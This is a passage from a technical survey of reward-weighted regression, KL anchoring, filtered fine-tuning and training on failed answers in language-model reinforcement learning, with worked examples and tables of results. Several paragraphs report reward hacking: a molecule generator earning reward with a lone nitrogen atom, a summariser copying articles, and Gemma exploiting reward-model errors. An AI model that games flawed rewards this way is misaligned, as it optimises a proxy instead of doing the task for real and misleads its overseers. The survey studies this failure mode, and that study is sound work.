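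Jaques and colleagues wrote that one of the control methods they built on had tied each policy to the one before it, as REPS and TRPO do, and they deliberately replaced that previous policy with a fixed copy of the pretrained network. In Bayesian terms, the evidence from the reward is counted once with a fixed reference, but again every round with a moving one.

Recounting does no harm if the reward is right. Suppose instead that the reward model gives the third answer in the example a 2 when it is really worth 0. The table follows a moving reference at η = 1:

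| Rounds | Mean score from the reward model | Mean true reward | Distance from the original (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.06 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.59 | 0.27 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 1.85 | 0.13 | 1.69 |
| 5 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 2.18 |

With a fixed reference and β = 1, the policy stops changing after the first round, when its true reward happens to be close to the best available. If the reference moves instead, later rounds make the overrated answer almost certain.

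The two fields also limited changes to the policy for different reasons. Robot designers wanted to protect the hardware and avoid relying too heavily on a small batch of data. Once new rollouts confirmed an improvement, they had no reason to stay near the old policy, because the camera or the task still scored the new behaviour correctly. In language model fine-tuning, the reward model was trained on a limited range of texts, and new samples do not correct its errors unless people judge them. Most of the text's fluency also comes from the reference model, and the reward may not measure fluency at all.

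A penalty only partly protects against a flawed reward. Jaques and colleagues also trained a network to write the formulas of drug-like molecules. Despite the penalty for moving away from the original network, it learned to earn reward with a single nitrogen atom or an endless chain of carbon. They had to add further penalties to the reward, much as Kober and Peters had rewritten theirs to close the ball-in-a-cup loophole. Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model on new human judgements during training, but their news summariser still copied 98% of its sentences whole from the articles. The judges preferred these summaries to human-written ones, probably in part because copying is quick to check, and staying near π_ref cannot correct mistakes in their judgements.

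The penalty may also add little beyond limiting the KL divergence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that Gao and colleagues compared penalised training with stopping at a given KL divergence. At equal divergence, the penalty raised the reward model's score but not the true reward.

### Back to the latest policy

Some language model training has returned to a moving reference. In iterative DPO, each round collects new preferences on answers from the latest model, which then becomes the reference. He and colleagues showed that several rounds produce the original model weighted by the exponential of the summed rewards divided by β, so the steps add up as in REPS. With exact rewards, the policy approaches the highest-reward policy, and the remaining gap shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of rounds.

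Their method speeds this up by pushing the model further in the direction of its last change after each round. In the exact case, three rounds with a push of half the last change sharpen the policy as much as 4.25 ordinary rounds, so part of the gain is equivalent to a lower β. The theory also shows that errors from a limited number of comparisons grow with the number of rounds and the size of the push. After three rounds on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the method won 31.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following that corrects for length, against about 30% for ordinary iterative DPO.

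Other work has dropped π_ref from the objective. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to limit a policy's change, all measured from the policy that produced the samples. As in REPS and TRPO, the limit is meant to keep each update reliable. It does not bound the total distance from the original model. Leaving that distance unbounded is easier to justify when a program checks the answers, because such a reward does not lose accuracy as the policy moves, although the policy may still find loopholes in it.

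Yao and colleagues are concerned with how to measure the change in the policy. PPO and GRPO limit the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities, which suits a small set of actions better than a vocabulary full of very rare tokens. Raising a token's probability from 0.00001 to 0.001 multiplies it by 100 but hardly alters the model's behaviour, whereas lowering one from 0.99 to 0.80 reduces it by only about a fifth but alters the behaviour a great deal.

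Their method, DRPO, instead penalises the squared change in probability. For a sampled token with an old probability of 0.3 and a limit of 0.2, the penalised optimum is 0.5 if the advantage is positive and 0.1 if it is negative. PPO with a band of 0.8 to 1.2 would remove the incentive to go above 0.36 or below 0.24. Past the limit, DRPO's gradient reverses and moves the probability back, whereas PPO's gradient vanishes. DRPO's penalty also grows with the size of the advantage, so rescaling the rewards does not move the limit. REPS obtained the same property by solving for η.

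DRPO made training more stable and efficient across several model sizes and architectures. In Yao and colleagues' ablations, ordinary KL penalties could do worse, because their gradients again depend on the ratio of probabilities. SPO, an earlier method with a similar smooth penalty, has the same weakness. It uses a weighted form of the χ² divergence, which Russo found underlies the imitation of successful answers.

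## Weighted regression applied to language models by name

RLHF and DPO share the exponential formula with the robot algorithms, but neither trains on weighted samples. Other researchers applied weighted regression itself to language models, usually citing RWR or AWR, and compared it with PPO or DPO. In 2025, for example, Mukherjee and colleagues used reward-weighted fine-tuning to train models that ask clarifying questions.

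### APA's squared error

Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, compared AWR with PPO and with their own algorithm, APA. Each action is a single token, and APA's target is the reference model with exponential weights:

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp( A(s,a) / η ) / Z(s)

AWR would fit this kind of target by weighting log-probabilities. APA instead minimises a squared error for each sampled token:

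loss = [ log π(a|s) − log π_ref(a|s) − A(s,a)/η ]²

At η = 0.1, a token with an advantage of 0.05 should become 1.65 times as probable as under π_ref, and one with an advantage of −0.05 should become 0.61 times as probable. Each token therefore has a target probability at which training stops adjusting it, and training lowers the probability of tokens with negative advantages.

This makes APA closely related to RLHF. At the first step on a new batch, before the policy has changed, APA's average gradient points in the same direction as a policy gradient with a KL penalty towards π_ref.

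The loss leaves out log Z(s). Zhu and colleagues argue that Z is close to one because advantages average zero under the policy that produced them, so only their squares and higher powers move Z away from one. This approximation is good if A/η is small. For two equally likely tokens with advantages of ±0.1, Z is 1.005 at η = 1 but 1.54 at η = 0.1, the value APA used in most tests.

Leaving out Z changes the target in APA, whereas in AWR it changed only how much each state counted. Without Z, the better of the two tokens would need a probability of 1.36, which is impossible. The squared error is smallest at 0.83, while the correct target is 0.88. The proof that APA reaches its target also assumes that log Z is zero.

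In the experiments, APA usually achieved higher reward than PPO at a similar distance from π_ref. The models had 125 million to 7 billion parameters, and they answered StackExchange questions, summarised Reddit posts and held helpful and harmless conversations. GPT-4 also rated APA's StackExchange answers above PPO's. In one run on the smallest model, PPO without its KL penalty achieved higher reward than APA but moved much further from π_ref.

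AWR did worse than APA throughout. On StackExchange it was unstable at every setting. On the two smaller conversation models it was stable but reached a lower reward than APA, and on a 7-billion-parameter model called Dolly its reward fell from the start.

### Whether the test was fair to AWR

Peng and colleagues designed AWR to reuse data from a buffer, and it did noticeably worse when they trained it only on samples from the latest policy. The APA paper describes a version of AWR that was also trained this way. It generated 64 answers, made two passes over them and then generated new ones.

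The temperature put AWR at a further disadvantage. At η = 0.1 its loss exploded, so Zhu and colleagues ran it at η = 1, which favours good tokens much less strongly, while APA kept 0.1. Peng and colleagues had encountered the same problem and capped the weights, which let them use a temperature of 0.05. The APA paper doesn't mention a cap for AWR.

Each round of AWR also reweights the latest policy, so its target moves, while APA's target is always built on π_ref. Zhu and colleagues attribute AWR's instability to this moving target. But their experiment also ran AWR without its buffer and cap, so it cannot show which of these differences caused the instability.

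On the other hand, APA and PPO also had only fresh samples, and fresh samples from a language model are fairly easy to generate. The test is a reasonable guide to what happens when someone puts AWR's loss into a PPO training program and changes nothing else.

The ranking reversed with a fixed dataset. Zhu and colleagues scored all the answers in the conversation dataset with a reward model and trained on them without generating new ones. AWR beat a language version of implicit Q-learning, and APA's performance dropped. APA sets targets only for tokens in the data, so it doesn't ensure sensible behaviour when the model generates other tokens. But even AWR added little to supervised fine-tuning, and each model had only one run.

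### Weighting a fixed set of answers

Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Leftover Lunch*, also worked with fixed data. They derived their method, A-LoL, from policy gradients, but it comes close to a weighted refit. It treats a whole answer as one action and gives it the weight

w = A(x,y) · clip( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x), 1 − ε, 1 + ε )

where ε is the width of the clipping band, as in PPO, and π_ref is a model already fine-tuned on the same data. The advantage is the answer's reward minus the reward that π_ref would be expected to earn on that prompt. A-LoL drops every answer with a negative advantage.

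A-LoL uses no exponential and no temperature. Without the importance ratio, it is RWR with the positive part of the advantage as the weight. In the three-answer example, this gives probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 0.5 and a mean reward of 1.50, at a distance of 1.06 nats. Exponential weighting gives a mean reward of 1.59 at the same distance. A-LoL also samples answers with high advantages more often during training, so in practice the advantage counts twice.

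The main test used LLaMA-7B on the helpful and harmless conversations, with a separate reward model scoring the results. The reference model scored 44.7.

| Method | Weight on each answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1 | 51.9 |
| Weighted behaviour cloning | Reward | 54.8 |
| A-LoL without the importance ratio | Advantage, if positive | 56.4 |
| A-LoL | Advantage, if positive, times the clipped ratio | 57.3 |
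| DPO | Learns from pairs | 58.6 |
| PPO | Learns from its own new answers | 48.0 |

Each refinement of the weight helped a little. A-LoL used only the preferred answer from each pair in the dataset and discarded about a third of those, yet it came close to DPO, which used both answers. DPO's answers were also nearly 60% longer. In human comparisons with the dataset's preferred answers, A-LoL won 53.5% and lost 30.7% on helpfulness, against 47.8% and 42.8% for DPO. PPO's low score is weak evidence about weighted regression, because its answers were less than half as long as the other methods' and mostly just safe.

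In a stronger test of filtering, Baheti and colleagues trained one chatbot on Reddit replies that readers had upvoted and another on replies they had downvoted. The reward was the sum of five scores for qualities such as fluency and safety. A-LoL reached a reward of 3.15 with the upvoted replies and 3.14 with the downvoted ones, after discarding 36% of the former and 48% of the latter. Only one of the five scores predicts readers' votes, so an unpopular reply could still do well on the other four and be a useful example.

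### Two reference policies at once

Direct advantage regression (DAR), from He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, is the most literal transfer of AWR to language models. It also combines the moving reference of robotics with the fixed one of RLHF by maximising

E_π[A] − α KL(π‖π_ref) − β KL(π‖π_old)

With η = α + β, the solution is proportional to

π_ref^(α/η) · π_old^(β/η) · exp( A/η )

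The samples come from π_old, so each one gets the weight

w = ( π_ref / π_old )^(α/η) · exp( A/η )

The first factor lowers the weight of answers that are now more probable than under π_ref. In the exact case, repeated rounds converge to π_ref · exp(r/α)/Z, the RLHF optimum with α as the penalty. The value of β therefore affects only how fast the policy converges.

DAR samples four answers to each prompt and subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward to get its advantage. The average replaces AWR's value network. DAR then divides the advantages by their standard deviation across the batch. It uses the same temperature (0.05) and cap (20) as AWR.

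He, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B with scores from a larger model, Qwen2-72B. They argue that scores carry more information than choices between two answers. GPT-4's harmlessness scores agreed with human preferences 79% of the time, compared with 56% when it had to choose directly.

The table gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4-Turbo preferred each method's answers to the reference. RLOO is a policy gradient method whose baseline for each answer is the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt.

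| Method | Reddit summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 65.9% | 72.9% | 82.2% |
| RLOO | 80.2% | 88.3% | 84.6% |
| Imitating the best of four | 98.1% | 88.3% | 84.4% |
| DAR | 98.3% | 92.7% | 85.8% |

DAR led on all three tasks, but the paper acknowledges that its PPO results were poor and cites studies that made PPO work better. The comparison with imitating the best of four answers is more informative. DAR clearly beat that method only on helpfulness, and it took four gradient steps per batch compared with one for imitation. The two were level on summaries, though DAR's were about 40% shorter. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations, DAR scored 8.53 and RLOO 8.50, a gap well within the variation between runs.

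### Supervised fine-tuning as a lower bound

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, used RWR to explain a method that developers already relied on. Suppose that π_ref is the policy that produced the data and R is an answer's reward, which is never negative. Importance weights express the expected reward of a new policy π in terms of the old samples:

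J(π) = E_ref[ R · π / π_ref ]

For any positive number u, u ≥ 1 + log u, with equality only at u = 1. Putting π/π_ref in place of u gives

J(π) ≥ J(π_ref) + E_ref[ R log π ] − E_ref[ R log π_ref ]

Only the middle term depends on π, and it is the objective of reward-weighted regression. If R is one for answers that pass a filter and zero for the rest, this term is the log-likelihood of the kept answers, so ordinary SFT on filtered data maximises a lower bound on the success rate. If graders supply quality scores, the same argument supports sampling better answers more often.

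The bound is exact when π = π_ref and loosens as the ratio π/π_ref moves away from one. For example, 40% of the original answers might pass the filter, and the policy might raise all their probabilities by the same factor. The bound is then 49% when the true success rate is 50%, 62% when it is 70%, and 77% when it is 100%.

A loose bound is harmless if the policy that maximizes it is also the best policy, as in that example, but it causes problems when success is partly luck. In Qin and Springenberg's toy problem, pulling the left lever succeeds half the time and pulling the right one always succeeds. If the data contain equal numbers of pulls of each lever, two thirds of the successes come from the right one. SFT on the successes then produces a policy that pulls the right lever two thirds of the time, although the best policy always pulls it.

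Their remedy, importance-weighted SFT, multiplies each kept example by q/π_ref, where q is a distribution the developer can choose. The bound is now exact at π = q. If q is the latest policy, each refit amounts to another round of RWR on the old data. In the lever problem, the probability of pulling the right lever rises from 2/3 to 4/5 and then 8/9. PoWER had similarly used importance weights to reuse old robot trials.

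Long answers make these weights hard to use, because the ratio for an answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1% more probable under q, the answer's weight is about 21,000. Qin and Springenberg therefore use a slightly outdated copy of the model as q, keep each token's contribution between 0.2 and 1.8, and also clip the weight of the whole answer. For control tasks, they instead shrink the logarithm of the weight by multiplying it by a constant. A constant of zero gives ordinary SFT.

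The method also needs π_ref's probabilities. When the policy that generated the data is unavailable, Qin and Springenberg estimate it by imitating the whole unfiltered dataset, which adds another source of error.

Importance-weighted SFT scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 64.1% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Standard SFT on the same data scored lower on both, though AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. On simulated walking and running tasks with fixed datasets, the method improved on plain imitation and was competitive with more elaborate offline algorithms. The comparison included AWAC and implicit Q-learning, which both use AWR's weighted fit.

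### Drift and a KL anchor

Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), a related method, weights each example by the probability that the current model assigns it. In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) analysed DFT as a form of RWR. They proved that DFT's bound is tighter than SFT's whenever the model assigns some examples a higher probability than others, but they also found that a model trained with DFT drifts from its starting point.

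The three-answer example shows how this can happen. After filtering, the middle answer is three times as probable as the best one. Importance-weighted SFT would keep that ratio at three because it divides by π_ref. DFT does not, so successive exact refits raise the ratio to 9, 27 and 81, although both answers passed the filter. The model concentrates on examples to which it already gives high probability, and fewer and fewer examples affect the update.

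Anchored SFT (ASFT) adds a penalty of 0.05 times KL(π_ref‖π), where π_ref is the model before fine-tuning. The table shows average accuracy on three medical tests for LLaMA-2-7B, which scored 31.4% before training.

| Method | 10,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 33.4% | 35.7% |
| SFT with the KL penalty | 31.0% | 31.9% |
| DFT | 29.2% | 38.1% |
| ASFT | 42.0% | 40.0% |

The penalty made plain SFT worse, and with 10,000 examples DFT scored below the model before fine-tuning. Only ASFT, which combines the penalty with DFT's reweighting, worked well at both sizes. In mathematics, where Qwen2.5-7B already had more of the necessary skill, the reweighting accounted for most of the improvement. DFT and ASFT both scored far above SFT, and with 30,000 examples DFT did as well as ASFT.

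Zhu, Su and colleagues measured drift in DFT. Their result does not show that Qin and Springenberg's method drifts in the same way, because that method uses clipping to limit the weights.

### Temperature, caps and effective samples

Developers of these methods ran into problems that robotics researchers already knew about, starting with the choice of temperature. In DAR's tests, temperatures of 0.01 to 0.05 worked well with a cap of 20, while 0.1 produced a worse policy. Raising or lowering the cap also made results worse.

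Such low temperatures are possible only because DAR caps the weights. If its standardised advantages follow a normal distribution, uncapped weights at η = 0.05 would put the target 200 nats away, and one answer would take nearly all the weight in a batch. With the cap, every answer more than 0.15 standard deviations above average gets the same weight, and these answers hold about 96% of the total, so DAR works almost like a filter. Leaving aside the factor for π_ref, the target is then only about 0.7 nats away, and the effective sample size is nearly half the batch.

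Robotics researchers had dealt with unreliable weights in similar ways. PoWER kept only the best rollouts, Peters and Kober discarded trials with very small importance weights, and the cap on the weights comes from AWR. Standardising the advantages also makes DAR's weights independent of the scale and offset of the rewards, as in REPS.

REPS computed the temperature η from a limit on how far the policy could move, whereas APA and DAR set it by hand. With a limit of 0.7 nats and the same normal distribution, REPS would set η to about 0.8 and need no cap on the weights. The target policy's mean advantage would be 1.2 standard deviations, compared with about 0.9 for DAR's capped weights, but the effective sample size would be about a quarter of the batch instead of nearly half.

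## Discarded failures and loss of variety

Because the weights in a refit are never negative, a bad answer becomes less likely only when good answers take a larger share of the probability. If a language model fails a problem in 31 of 32 attempts, filtered fine-tuning trains the model on the one solution and discards the 31 failures, which took just as much compute to generate.

This indirect pressure also lowers the scores of good answers that the model did not sample. In the three-answer example, suppose the first answer is wrong, the other two are right, and the model samples the second. A gradient step that raises the second answer's log-probability changes the three scores in the proportions −0.6, 0.7 and −0.1, so the third answer's score falls even though it is also right. If the model samples the first answer instead, a step that lowers its log-probability changes the scores in the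 proportions −0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, so the scores of both right answers rise.

### Why subtraction fails

The obvious remedy is to raise the log-probability of good answers and lower that of bad ones:

Σ_good π_old(y) log π(y) − Σ_bad π_old(y) log π(y)

In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) explain why this objective has no maximum. In the example, cutting the wrong answer's probability from 1% to 0.1% adds about 1.4 to the objective. Every further tenfold cut adds the same amount, although the success rate barely changes. Because all the answers share one network, endlessly lowering the probability of a few eventually damages the rest. When Le Roux and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B this way on a fixed set of its own solutions to GSM8K problems, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. By the end, most outputs lacked the phrase that was supposed to introduce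 the final answer.

REINFORCE avoids this by drawing new samples after each step, so an answer that has become rare hardly ever receives another push.

### Failures in the EM derivation

Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, found a bounded version by going back to Dayan and Hinton's EM argument. The E-step multiplies the reference policy by the probability of success, which is one minus the probability of failure:

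q(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · (1 − p(failure|x,y)) / Z(x)

The M-step still maximises Σ q log π. Multiplying out the bracket gives, apart from a constant and the factor 1/Z(x),

−Σ π_ref(y|x) · p(failure|x,y) · log π(y|x) − KL(π_ref‖π)

The first term lowers the probability of failures. The second, a KL term, follows from the same derivation and keeps the policy close to the reference model's other behavior. The PMPO algorithm gives this KL term an adjustable strength β and can add the usual term for successes.

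In the three-answer example, training on failures alone with β = 1 gives probabilities of 0, 0.75 and 0.25, the same as filtering. With β = 2 the probabilities change less, to 0.43, 0.43 and 0.14, and with β below 1 the objective again has no maximum. This fits the experiments on simulated bodies, where training on failures alone worked only with β above about 1, while training on successes alone worked equally well for β from 0 to 2.

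With exact probabilities, learning from failures leads to the same policy as learning from successes. The results differ when samples are few, because the KL term can preserve the probability of good unsampled answers. MPO had used the same KL term in its M-step, but to slow the loss of exploration. PMPO needs an accurate value for the term, so for language models Abdolmaleki and colleagues compute it from the full distribution over each next token.

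One experiment used 140,000 recorded rollouts of a robot-arm stacking task to test the effect of failures. A value function trained on all 140,000 labelled each action in the first 40,000 as accepted or rejected, according to the sign of the action's advantage.

| Training signal | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitation of all rollouts | 24 |
| Imitation and accepted actions | 26 |
| Accepted actions alone | 27 |
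| Imitation and rejected actions | 77 |
| All three | 93 |

The contrast is so large partly because Abdolmaleki and colleagues built the dataset to show it, labelling many bad rollouts and few good ones. They also trained Gemma 2B, a small language model, on 500,000 prompts with four answers each, accepting the two that a reward model scored highest and rejecting the others. Training on both accepted and rejected answers raised the reward faster than training on either alone. It also led Gemma to exploit the reward model's errors fastest, and GPT-4's preference for Gemma's answers began to fall partway through training.

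### Tapered weights

Le Roux and colleagues' method, TOPR, needs no KL term. It multiplies the gradient for each failure by the importance weight π/π_old, capped at one. Once a failure's probability has fallen from 0.6 to 0.06, its weight is 0.1, and the weight approaches zero as the probability does. They proved that this keeps the objective bounded, and that any fixed minimum above zero for the failure weights would make it unbounded again. Successes always have a weight of one, as in supervised fine-tuning, so the model can quickly learn a right answer that it rarely gives.

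On GSM8K, with 16 solutions per training problem and no new samples, TOPR beat both PPO and DPO. PPO made little progress because most solutions soon moved outside its clipping range, where the gradient is zero. Training only on the successes was stable, but it produced a substantially less accurate model than TOPR did and left more problems that the model rarely or never solved.

Accuracy was highest when successful answers made up about 10–20% of the total weight, and it dropped markedly when they made up more than half. A developer can set this share by choosing the baseline subtracted from each reward. If half the answers are right and the rewards are 1 and −1, a baseline of 0.8 turns them into 0.2 and −1.8, so successes carry 10% of the weight. A baseline of −1 gives failures a weight of zero, which is the same as filtering them out.

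Le Roux and colleagues applied this to repeated rounds of training by keeping only the first correct solution among 64 attempts at each problem and filling the rest of the batch with failures. Accuracy on GSM8K reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for ordinary sampling. The technique helped less on the harder MATH problems in the early rounds, when correct solutions were still scarce.

### Group-relative policy optimisation

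GRPO, which became popular after DeepSeek used it to train R1, keeps negative weights under control mainly by drawing fresh samples. The advantage of answer i compares it with the rest of its group:

A_i = ( r_i − mean(r) ) / std(r)

If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If seven are right, the values are 0.38 and −2.65, so the rarer outcome always has the larger advantage in absolute value. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage, and PPO's clipping limits how far each token's probability can move. The group's statistics replace the value model that PPO requires, as *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) explains. Yao and colleagues also use the name GRPO for a version that subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

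GRPO can learn from failed answers, but only when another answer in the same group succeeds, because a group in which every answer fails has no effect on the update. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, all the answers in a group of eight will fail 92% of the time.

### What wrong solutions are worth

In an early study, *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) compared the benefit of wrong solutions with that of extra data. They had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new mathematics problems with solutions and fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on them. Adding the fine-tuned model's own correct solutions helped as much as doubling the number of problems, and adding wrong solutions in the right way helped as much as using eight times as many problems. Error fell slowly with more data, however. By their fitted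 curves, eight times the data cuts the error rate by only about 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH.

Whether the wrong solutions helped depended on how they were used. Training with DPO on pairs of whole right and wrong solutions did not improve on supervised fine-tuning, because a wrong solution can contain many good steps and a right one can contain some bad steps. Setlur and colleagues instead estimated the value of each step in a wrong solution by sampling continuations from it. They cut the solution off at the first step with the lowest chance of success and trained the model to prefer a correct solution to this fragment.

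Setlur and colleagues proved that DPO, on a particular distribution of pairs that share every step before the one being compared, has the same optimum as a fit that weights each step by exp(advantage/β), as AWR does. These weights are all positive, but failed solutions still affect the fit because they reveal which steps have a low advantage. A filter that checks only the final answer gives every step in a correct solution the same weight. When Setlur and colleagues inserted misleading steps into correct solutions, a model trained on the altered solutions did worse than the supervised model that had generated the originals.

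### The case for filtering

Filtering avoids the problem of coarse labels on failures, and its objective is always bounded. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested how much less accurate this simpler method is. They trained two models on competition and school mathematics, drawing four answers to each of 1,024 prompts per round, and tuned every method separately. Their version of RAFT fine-tunes only on correct answers from the latest model, and RAFT++ adds PPO's importance weights and clipping. The scores are average accuracy on three sets of test problems.

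| Method | Learns from failures | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | Yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ scored within a point of GRPO on both models and clearly beat REINFORCE, which used failures without a baseline. In Chaudhry's comparison, the filter that trailed GRPO by eight or nine points had drawn its samples only once.

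RAFT++ also learned faster than GRPO at first, but after about 100 rounds its progress slowed and GRPO overtook it. By then the entropy of RAFT++'s answers had fallen sharply. Entropy is the average of −log π, and it is zero for a policy that always gives the same answer. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to this loss of variety, because a model that keeps repeating one approach has little new to learn from.

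In separate tests on the Llama model, they changed one element of REINFORCE at a time. Removing prompts with only wrong answers helped most, while dividing by the standard deviation added little. They conclude that GRPO's main advantage is that it ignores prompts on which every answer fails. This doesn't fully explain the results, because subtracting the group's mean reward also gives those prompts zero weight, yet REINFORCE with only that change did not reach a higher reward.

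### Training on failures alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, separated the two signals by training one version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that learned only from correct answers and another that learned only from wrong ones. Both versions trained on the MATH problems, with eight fresh answers per prompt. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. Pass@1 measures how reliable the model is in a single attempt, while pass@256 shows how many problems it can solve at all when given 256 attempts.

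| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | AIME 2025, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Successes only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Failures only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Successes at one tenth of full weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

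The model that never trained on a correct answer improved almost as much as the others on a single attempt and lost nothing at 256 attempts. The model trained on successes did worse than the untrained one on MATH when given four or more attempts. The AIME figures at k = 256 are less reliable because the test is small. Xiong and colleagues reported only average accuracy, so the small gap they found between RAFT++ and GRPO is compatible with a larger loss of variety.

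The difference comes from the gradients. A step against a wrong token moves probability from that token to the alternatives in proportion to the probability they already had, so the most likely alternatives gain the most. A step towards a correct token takes probability from every alternative, right or wrong. Training on failures also stops on its own once the model no longer makes the mistake.

Training on failures alone works only if the model's next most plausible ideas are good. If a model has no good idea about a problem, pushing down one wrong answer mostly raises another. Zhu and colleagues tested mainly Qwen models, which are strong at mathematics, and that may be why their result seems to conflict with the harm that Xiong and colleagues found from training on prompts where every answer was wrong. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, accuracy also declined when training on failures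 alone continued for hundreds of steps. Keeping the successes at a tenth of their weight prevented this, and that ratio is close to the best balance for TOPR.

### How variety disappears

Reweighting cannot raise the probability of an answer that starts at zero, which the convergence proofs had to allow for. Suppose the third answer in the example starts at zero and the others at 0.6 and 0.4. Exponential weighting at η = 1 moves the policy to 0.36, 0.64 and 0, and further rounds move it towards 0, 1 and 0. Its mean reward therefore approaches 1, although the third answer has a reward of 2. In practice, an answer too rare to be sampled is lost in the same way.

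Sampling can also remove answers that are just as good as those that remain. Under exact weighting, two equally good answers that start out equally likely stay equally likely. But a model refit to ten samples learns whatever split those samples show, such as six to four, and the next round starts from that split. The chance that two draws give different answers falls by a tenth per round on average, from 50% to 6% after 20 rounds. Hinton had compared reward weighting to a genetic algorithm, and geneticists call this effect drift.

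Policy gradients concentrate the policy even without sampling error. If the second and third answers both earn 1 and the first earns 0, the gradient raises their scores by 0.18 and 0.06, because the second answer is three times as common. The second answer therefore becomes even more common relative to the third, although both earn the same reward. An exact filter would preserve the ratio between their probabilities.

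Robotics researchers had seen the same problem. RWR can lose nearly all its exploration in one update, and REPS could stall in table tennis when the first policy was poor. For ball-in-a-cup, losing variety was acceptable once the robot had a reliable throw. Many language model users likewise want only one good answer. But variety matters to anyone who samples many answers and checks them, and to a developer who needs new successes for the next round of training.

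### Sharpening or new abilities

Comparing trained models with their starting points at large k makes the loss clear. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* for mathematics, programming and problems with images, using models of up to 32 billion parameters. The trained models were better on a single attempt, but the originals overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. When Yue and colleagues trained a model themselves, its single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while its pass@256 fell.

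Training can raise a model's average accuracy on one attempt while lowering its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds. For example, if training changes the model's success rate from 20% to 90% on one problem and from 2% to 0.01% on another, average accuracy on one attempt rises from 11% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 51%.

Yue and colleagues concluded that current training makes the model's existing solutions more frequent and adds no new ways of reasoning. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve almost every problem that its trained version solved. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, although that check covered only two problems. To test whether the base model was simply guessing answers over hundreds of attempts, they read its reasoning for the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and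 found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25.

Six training algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, gave similar results, but training on solutions from a stronger model raised success at every k.

Other researchers have disputed both the measure and the conclusion. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that some found reinforcement learning does encourage correct reasoning when the measure includes the steps as well as the final answer, and that others found longer, carefully controlled training can extend the range of problems a model solves. Zhu and colleagues found that training on failures did not reduce pass@256, so the outcome also depends on the weights.

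Cai and colleagues' own experiments support both sides. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, ordinary GRPO lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. With a small amount of help from a stronger model, the average ended 9.8 points above that of the original models. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues drew 256 answers per problem to find problems the model could barely solve or could not solve at all. The stronger model wrote solutions to 20 problems near that boundary. The weaker model trained on these solutions, then trained with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

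This result shows that a few demonstrations can make more problems available for practice. Kober and Peters's robot needed its demonstration for the same reason. The result does not show that reinforcement learning extends a model's range unaided, because the teacher's solutions added information that the model's own samples lacked. The experiments in this dispute also used fairly small models and short training, and none covers the long training runs of the leading laboratories.

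### Controls on entropy

Robotics researchers slowed the loss of variety by limiting how much each update could change the policy. REPS limited the overall change, while MPO limited changes to the spread of actions much more tightly than changes to their average. A language model has no separate setting for spread, so developers have to control it through the token probabilities.

One common way to preserve variety is to raise the upper limit of PPO's clipping band, for example from 1.2 to 1.28. With the lower limit of 1.2, a token's probability can rise from 0.01 only to 0.012 before its gradient vanishes, while a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6. Yao and colleagues add that rare tokens are often exploratory. When Xiong and colleagues gave RAFT++ the wider band, its entropy stabilised and it performed better late in training.

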